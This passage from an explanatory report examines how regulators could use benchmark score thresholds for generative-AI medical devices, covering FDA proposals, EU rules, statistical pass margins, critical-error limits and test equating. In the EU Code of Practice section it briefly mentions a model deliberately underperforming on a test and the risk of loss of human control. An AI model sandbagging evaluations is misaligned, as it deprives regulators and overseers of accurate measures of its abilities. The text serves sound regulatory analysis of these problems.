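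The FDA also raises the possibility of using synthetic data and virtual patients, and asks how developers should account for their differences from real data and patients. The failure of Bean and colleagues' simulated patients is a reason for caution about this approach.

For open-ended answers, the result also depends on whom the device has to match. The FDA mentions a clinical reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus represents the standard of care, and a median clinician in practice. Suppose a panel agrees on the right advice for 100 cases, and the device gives that advice in 88 of them while the median clinician gives it in 85. The device does slightly better than the median clinician but still departs from the panel's advice in 12 cases.

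Wilson Sonsini describes two further options. The test could measure a doctor working with the device rather than the device alone. It could also compare the device with what would otherwise have happened, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A mediocre device could look valuable by that comparison but unsafe compared with a panel of experts. The FDA hasn't chosen among these comparators, and it is also asking how large the studies should be.

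### Testing again after approval

A device's underlying model may change within months of the device passing a benchmark, so the FDA is considering retesting devices against preset benchmark thresholds, both on a schedule and after events such as a model change. Independent clinicians could also review samples of real conversations, while the company monitored for gradual decline in performance.

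The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of the model, while monitoring continues as the product changes, and that expensive early studies can bankrupt a company.

But monitoring detects some failures only after they have affected patients. That may be acceptable for advice about poison ivy, but much less so for insulin doses. Lenz also notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after approval to fill some gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

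If a company re-benchmarks a device on the same test and keeps adjusting its prompts until the device passes, it will overfit the prompts to that test. To prevent this, part of the test would have to be new, or at least hidden, each time.

### What has happened since August?

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. More than 500 comments gave widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

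The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, made one of the more detailed criticisms in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two-axis grid as a way to think about risk, but objects to using it to automatically trigger a particular kind of review. The Chamber argues that a small difference in how a company describes its product could then bring very different obligations, and that companies might design around the boundary rather than reduce the risk. The Chamber wants clear criteria with worked examples, and requirements that rise gradually.

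The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It wants companies to show how a device performs on defined tasks, such as collecting relevant information or recognising when a patient needs urgent help, without implying that the device has human-like general competence. This seems right, since a model's exam score is a poor predictor of its performance on other tasks. The FDA's ten elements are already closer to the Chamber's approach than to a single exam, so the two sides may differ less than the wording suggests.

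Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers accountable for a device's safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

The FDA has not followed the paper with a formal policy. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the feedback would inform future guidance. On 20 October, US and UK regulators discussed their work on more suitable frameworks at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. (The MHRA is Britain's medicines and devices regulator.)

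Formal guidance may take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, the agency developed its policy partly through decisions on individual products. The first benchmark thresholds for generative AI may likewise appear in a single company's application.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

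Some researchers want to go further and license clinical AI. Bressman and colleagues argued in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) that device regulation is poorly suited to systems that do a clinician's work, and that licensure is a better model. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensure framework in *JAMA* in 2026, and the FDA cites it in its discussion paper.

In a passage that Eglovitch quotes, the FDA summarises two recent papers which argue that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device framework. The papers instead propose a system modelled on medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

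Licensing is attractive because a licence covers a range of work. Device law is based on a stated use, which is awkward for a system that can discuss almost any symptom. Doctors also earn independence gradually, and an AI system could likewise start under close supervision. In these proposals an exam is only the first requirement, so they don't rely on it alone to predict safe practice.

The analogy with doctors has limits beyond the difficulty of applying a human pass mark to a model. A supplier can replace a model between one appointment and the next, whereas a doctor doesn't change overnight. A dangerous error in a popular model could also affect millions of people, rather than one doctor's patients.

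Licensing could also make it less clear who is responsible for mistakes. A medical board can suspend a doctor, who then loses income and reputation. Suspending a model would remove it from use, but any penalty would have to fall on a company. A licensing law would therefore still need to specify who is responsible, as the provider groups are asking the FDA to do.

### Utah's prescription renewals

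Utah has already tried a form of supervised practice. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews certain existing prescriptions. The pilot runs under a state programme that relaxes rules for experiments, and it excludes controlled substances. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system handles that class without prior review.

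The figure of 250 specifies only the amount of supervision. To work as a threshold, it would have to be paired with a required rate of agreement with the physicians and a rule for what happens if the system falls short.

Doctronic had reported that its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That was a different task, so the figure doesn't show how well it handles renewals. Agreement rates can also mislead when most requests are routine. If physicians would refuse only 5% of renewals, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time and miss every dangerous case. A better requirement would set a separate minimum agreement rate for renewals that should be refused.

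### Medical devices in Europe and South Korea

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as under US law, a product's treatment depends first on the purpose for which the company sells it. Article 61 requires the manufacturer to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence it needs. Annex I requires software to be repeatable, reliable and suitable for its intended use. A model that gives different advice on identical runs might not meet this requirement, but the regulation sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how often the advice can change.

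The risk class depends largely on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence.

Under EU guidance on medical software, the manufacturer has to show that the software's output is linked to the medical condition, that the software produces it accurately and reliably, and that it is clinically useful for the intended patients. Benchmarks mainly help to show accuracy and reliability.

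The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add duties for medical devices that a notified body must check. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The law encourages the development of benchmarks but doesn't give a number for "appropriate". These duties don't yet apply.

South Korea's regulator, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, issued guidance specifically for generative AI devices in January 2025. It includes case studies and advice on preparing an application, according to a ministry presentation to other regulators (MFDS, 2025). It also contains criteria for evaluating clinical safety and effectiveness, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025).

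### Benchmarks as a trigger for extra duties

The AI Act also uses benchmarks outside the approval of medical products. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, training data, computing power, kinds of input and output, number of users, and "benchmarks and evaluations" of its capabilities. The annex doesn't name a benchmark or set a required score. A MedQA result could be one piece of evidence about a model's abilities, but even a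 score of 100% wouldn't automatically put the model in this group.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers how hard developers must search for a model's best score. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

Signatories to the Code agree to evaluate systemic risks with state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes fine-tuning a model as well as adjusting its prompts, tools and computing time. They should reduce the chance of underestimating what the model can do, and guard against it deliberately doing badly on a test. Their effort has to match what a capable malicious user could achieve, and the tools they test with have to match those the model is likely to have in normal use.

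The FDA wants to know how a product performs as sold, while the Code covers what someone could get the underlying model to do. They therefore call for different scores from the same model, and these can be far apart. For example, a prompt search raised GPT-5's score on Medec by almost 12 points.

The Code doesn't require this search for ordinary medical ability, such as diagnosing pneumonia. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Tests of biological knowledge matter for the first of these.

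## When does a score threshold tell a regulator something?

The FDA and the EU's Code of Practice call for different scores because they guard against opposite mistakes. A minimum-score threshold is meant to keep weak products away from patients, so the danger is overrating a product. Underrating a model is the danger with a trigger threshold, which is meant to catch powerful models.

### Which score for which threshold?

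To check whether a model meets a minimum score, a regulator should test the deployed configuration with prompts like those people really write, including vague prompts and ones with typing errors. The best-elicited score would overstate how well the model works for patients, who don't supply worked examples or ask a question five times and take the most common answer.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found that even small changes to a case lower the score. They based a benchmark on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They then made 1,000 variants by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, for example by adding an illness to the patient's history. Every model did worse on the variants. For a small part of the benchmark, testers also typed the cases into the products by hand. Wherever a comparison was possible,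 the products scored lower than they had through a programming interface. (The two rounds of testing were some weeks apart, so updates may explain part of the gap.)

Giving every system the same good prompt wouldn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete recommendations in the prompt, general models improved but specialised clinical tools got worse, probably because those tools already had detailed instructions.

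A trigger threshold needs the best-elicited score, because a model given a weak prompt scores lower than it can. If a regulator had set both the minimum and the trigger at 90% on MedQA in late 2023, a product that used GPT-4 Turbo with five random solved examples would have failed the minimum, since the model apparently scored 83.9% that way. The model would still have reached the trigger, because it scored 90.2% with Medprompt. Both results would have been correct, since the product's users would have had a system that scored 84%, while anyone willing to program Medprompt could have had one that scored 90%.

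The two thresholds also give developers opposite incentives. A company will search hard for prompts that raise its model's score if a high score lets it sell its product, but has a reason to stop searching early if a high score brings extra duties. A rule that imposes duties above a threshold therefore has to specify how much effort the search must involve, and ideally outsiders would do some of the searching. Whoever does it should score the best prompt on questions not used in the search, so that a model doesn't cross the threshold by luck.

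AI developers already use triggers in their safety policies, but they usually define them by dangerous abilities rather than exam scores. One example, from a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Testers can have novices simulate the main steps with and without the model, then compare how often they succeed. A medical exam score could at most be a cheap early sign that a model needs this kind of test.

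### How far above 90% must a score be?

If the law requires 90% accuracy, a test score of exactly 90% is not enough to establish that a product meets the requirement, because a product with a true accuracy of 89% would score at least 90% on a 300-question test about a third of the time.

The usual remedy is to require the lower end of the margin of error to reach 90%. Only the risk of overrating the product matters here, so a one-sided 95% test is enough, which uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96:

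score − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) ≥ 90%

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. On 1,000 questions, the product has to score about 91.5%. On 300 questions, it needs about 92.5%. (An exact calculation is slightly stricter, at 91.6% and 93.0%.)

For a trigger at 90%, the allowance for luck should go the other way. To show that a model is below the line, a developer would need a best-elicited score of 88.3% or less on 1,000 questions. Between 88.3% and 91.5%, the test can't show which side of the line the model is on, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A better prompt may turn up later, so a cautious regulator would add a further margin to a trigger.

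US regulation already includes this calculation. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets seven accuracy requirements for the glucose monitors mentioned earlier, and in each one the lower one-sided 95% bound has to exceed the required percentage.

The FDA was less strict with IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it authorised, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The goal was to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system detected 173 of 198, or about 87%. The 95% interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the result didn't rule out a true rate below 85%, although the whole interval was above a lower limit that the team had also set in advance. Under the glucose-monitor rule, IDx-DR would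 have needed to detect 176 of the 198 patients.

### Allowing for differences between prompts

The 91.5% figure assumes that the score would be the same with any reasonable prompt, but scores usually vary from one prompt to another. If the prompts people use have scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tester tries k of them on the same n questions, the standard error of the average becomes:

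√(0.02²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

A single prompt might happen to be a lucky one, so the product needs a much larger margin. Testing several prompts brings it down again:

| Prompts tested on the same 1,000 questions | Average score needed to show 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% |
| 5 | 92.1% |
| 10 | 91.8% |
| 20 | 91.7% |

Adding prompts lowers the required score more than adding questions. With one prompt, the required score would still be 93.3% even with an unlimited number of questions. Five prompts on 300 questions would lower it to 92.9% and produce 1,500 answers to mark, half as many as one prompt on 3,000 questions.

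The table treats the 2-point figure as known. If the tester estimated it from only five prompts, the multiplier would have to rise from 1.645 to as much as 2.13.

An average over prompts can still hide a kind of prompt on which the product does badly. A product might score 95% on each of four kinds of prompt and 80% on messages full of typing errors, for an average of 92%. The regulator could therefore set a separate minimum score for each kind, since high scores on the other prompts don't help patients who make typing errors.

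### A few dangerous errors

Suppose two products each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. One makes 50 harmless mistakes, such as recommending an unnecessary follow-up visit. The other makes 40 harmless mistakes and 10 that could kill someone. Regulators should treat these products differently even though their accuracy is the same.

A critical-error limit deals with this by counting dangerous mistakes separately. The glucose-monitor rule allows no readings below 70 mg/dL when the true value is above 180, and no readings above 180 when the true value is below 70. A patient who saw a false high reading might inject insulin when their blood sugar was already too low.

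Japan's medical licensing exam similarly sets a limit of three forbidden options. *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* (Kasai et al., 2023) gives two examples of ChatGPT choosing one. In one question, a dying man begs his doctor to let him die that day. ChatGPT chose to help him die at once, which is illegal in Japan. In another, it prescribed a diabetes tablet to a pregnant woman despite the risk to the fetus. GPT-4 stayed within the limit in every year tested, but GPT-3 and ChatGPT (with questions in Japanese) did not.

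High accuracy doesn't guarantee a pass under the forbidden-options rule. On 275 questions from the 2024 exam, o1-preview scored 98.2%, with five wrong answers. Nori and colleagues didn't apply the rule, under which the model would have failed if four of those five answers were forbidden choices. That is unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the score alone. *KokushiMD-10* (2025) has since compared 33 models against the official pass rules, including this one.

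A limit of three may be too lenient for AI, because an AI product may go straight to thousands of patients. A Japanese student who passes still has two years of residency, where senior doctors can catch mistakes.

Regulators also have to count harm from missing advice. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, three physicians rated each possible action for a case, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a vital test. The grading program was strict about advice that a system implied but didn't spell out, so the true share may be lower. Still, a limit that counted only harmful recommendations would miss most of the severe errors. A product could meet that limit by recommending nothing, although doing nothing carried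 a risk of severe harm in 37% of the cases.

A limit on missed emergencies needs a matching limit on false alarms, since a triage product could otherwise pass by sending everyone to hospital.

Showing that critical errors are rare takes many test cases. If a product makes no critical errors in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of critical errors is below about 3/n. A perfect record on 100 cases shows that the rate is under about 3%. Showing that it is under 1% takes about 300 cases without a critical error, and showing that it is under 0.1% takes about 3,000. Each case must also give the product a real chance to make one, and most exam questions don't. A regulator would do better to write a separate set of risky cases than to look for critical errors in a general exam.

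### When does passing mean anything?

A pass is informative only if unsafe products are much less likely to pass than safe ones. Suppose half of the products that companies submit are safe enough. If 95% of the safe products and 20% of the unsafe ones pass, a product that passes has an 83% chance of being safe. If 90% of the unsafe ones pass instead, that chance is only 51%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass.

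**A defined use.** A product can be safe enough to explain what an MRI scan is without being safe enough to decide who needs one. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical systems into four levels: systems that inform, extract and summarise records, recommend, or act under supervision. The paper treats exam questions as an easy way to check factual knowledge at the two lower levels. Systems that make recommendations need evidence about their judgment and how well they estimate their own uncertainty.

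**Evidence that the score predicts results for patients.** An almost identical version of IDx-DR had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points more than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to image quality, because ordinary clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs. The trial also used a more demanding reference test, which covered more of the retina. The drop was much larger when members of the public used language models to assess symptoms. A regulator could check whether scores predict clinical results by testing several products on the benchmark and in a clinical study, then comparing how they rank on each.

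A score threshold is more informative when the test questions are new and secret, because models can memorise published ones. Wu and colleagues published some of their cases and kept the others private. To check that memorisation would show up in the scores, they had two models memorise the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison had such a gap. Secret questions can still leak during testing if the company running the model stores them, so the team asked the makers of the clinical tools to provide access without storing any data.

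The regulator has to specify the product version, prompts, grading method and number of attempts before testing. The number of attempts matters because a product with a true accuracy of exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of passing the one-sided test in one attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with new questions each time.

On the full MedQA test set, a product would have to score about 96.0% to meet a 95% requirement, even without allowing for differences between prompts. Errors in the answer key limit a medically perfect model to about 97%, which leaves about one percentage point of room. A product could fail for giving correct answers that the key lists as wrong.

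**Retesting after changes.** A new prompt or underlying model can change a product's answers, so the old test result may no longer apply. The makers of IDx-DR later paired an improved version with a cheaper, handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study of this new version, which ran at eight clinics from March to November 2023, with FDA input on its goals and design. Nine months is manageable for a new camera but too long for a chatbot whose model changes several times a year, and a benchmark is much easier to repeat.

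### Keeping the pass mark comparable

If a regulator keeps replacing the questions, their difficulty will vary. A harder set makes the 90% requirement stricter even though nobody has decided to raise the standard.

Human exams have the same problem. On the general section of Japan's medical licensing exam, candidates needed 230 out of 300 in 2024 but 221 in 2025, according to the health ministry's results announcements (MHLW's *第118回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2024) and *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025)). The exam-preparation company M3E judged the 2025 exam harder in its review of the questions, *第119回医師国家試験・総評* (2025). Almost the same share of candidates passed each year, 92.4% in 2024 and 92.3% in 2025. The pass mark for the required section stayed at 160 out of 200.

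To judge the difficulty of an AI test, a regulator would need equating, which separates the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the candidates. The share of products that pass wouldn't be enough, because few products would be tested and they might all have improved since the previous test. In a common form of equating, the new exam repeats some questions from the old one. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder, so the examiners lower the pass mark.

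For AI, there is a simpler way. A person who takes two exams in a row gets tired and may learn from the first, but a model with fixed weights starts each one fresh. A regulator could keep a panel of such models and run them on every new set of questions. Linear equating then converts a score x on the old set into the equivalent score y on the new one:

y = m₂ + (s₂/s₁)(x − m₁)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of the panel's scores on the old set, and m₂ and s₂ are those for the new set. If the panel averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points on the old set, and 76% with a standard deviation of 10 points on the new one, the old pass mark of 90% becomes 76 + (10/8) × 10, or 88.5%.

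Item response theory, a more detailed method, gives every question a difficulty b and every candidate an ability θ. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is:

1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The regulator would set a required ability rather than a required percentage, then calculate the score that ability should produce on each new set of questions.

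*Beyond Benchmarks* recommends item response theory for medical AI, partly because it can put different tests on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group, already does this for general AI benchmarks. In its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on the common scale, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158. In Japan, a government-funded project has tried equating questions for a computer-based medical exam (河北, 2026, *ICTを利用した医師国家試験の評価方法の開発と検証のための研究*).

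Equating can go wrong if the old questions have leaked. Models that had memorised them would score too high on the old set, the new set would look harder than it is, and the regulator would wrongly lower the pass mark. The panel should therefore consist of models whose training ended before anyone wrote the old questions. It also needs regular review, because questions that are hard for older models aren't always hard for newer ones.

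### Clinicians, trials and monitoring

A 90% threshold doesn't show how well patients would do without the product, but a comparison with clinicians can. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same kind of reference standard. The studies involved different patients, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with IDx-DR's 87%. But a regulator that insisted on 90% might have blocked a system that was better than a specialist's examination, in a country where fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as they should.

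If a product is meant to help doctors, the relevant comparison is between doctors with and without it. Wu and colleagues ran such a trial with 101 US physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 raised their scores, but they still scored lower than leading models alone. Many hardly used the AI, and others often left out good advice it gave them. The model's own score would therefore have overstated what a patient gained from it.

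The trial still measured written plans rather than patients' health. A trial that follows patients would give better evidence, but such trials are slow and expensive. The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people at ten clinics to test one version of a product with a single task. A chatbot that discusses hundreds of conditions would need a far larger study to test each one properly.

Monitoring after release can find errors too rare for any of these tests to catch. If a product gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations and has 10,000 conversations a day, it makes about ten errors daily. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1% of the conversations would see one roughly every ten days. By then about 100 patients would have received dangerous advice. Automated reviewers could read every conversation, but Garcia and Sidulova warn that the reviewers' mistakes carry over into the results, so people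 would have to keep checking the reviewers' work.

These methods work best in sequence. A benchmark can cheaply screen out products that lack basic knowledge or make obviously dangerous errors. Clinicians or a trial can then test the remaining products as thoroughly as the risk requires, and monitoring can catch problems that the earlier tests missed. For a product that explains medical terms, the benchmark and some monitoring may be enough.

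### Should the number be fixed?

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that everyone knows the rule in advance. A small company can check whether its product is likely to pass before paying to apply, and a reviewer can treat companies of any size the same way. A fixed number is also hard to negotiate away. If the rule requires only "appropriate" accuracy, the maker of a product that scores 89% can argue that it is close enough to 90%, and a reviewer under pressure may agree.

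A score threshold is also quick and inexpensive to check again after every update, which matters more for language models than for most medical devices. A regulator that relied only on trials would have to delay updates for months or let untested versions reach patients.

The main argument against relying on a score threshold is that companies will train for the test. Garcia and Sidulova cite a study of 51 models in which small changes to a well-known programming benchmark lowered performance by an average of 39.4%. Secret questions prevent memorisation, but a company can still practise on thousands of similar ones. Its product may then get better at test cases without getting better with patients, which would weaken the link between score and outcome. The regulator would have to recheck that link from time to time, which would reduce the savings.

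Fixed score thresholds can also go out of date quickly. A score of 90% on MedQA was a record in November 2023, but by 2026 even a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware could beat it.

A minimum score can still be useful when every product meets it. Most drivers pass an eyesight test, but the test keeps people who can't see well enough off the road. If patients need products that score at least 90% on a good test, the rule is working when every product does. The regulator only has to raise the minimum if the original one was too low, perhaps because no product could do better at the time.

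A trigger threshold is harder to keep useful, because it is supposed to single out unusual models. A trigger of 90% on MedQA would have caught only the best systems in 2023 and would catch small, ordinary ones today. Raising it every year would keep the number of models above it small, but a model doesn't become less dangerous because others have caught up with it. A regulator that cares about a particular harm should tie the trigger to the ability to cause that harm, and accept that more models may cross it over time.
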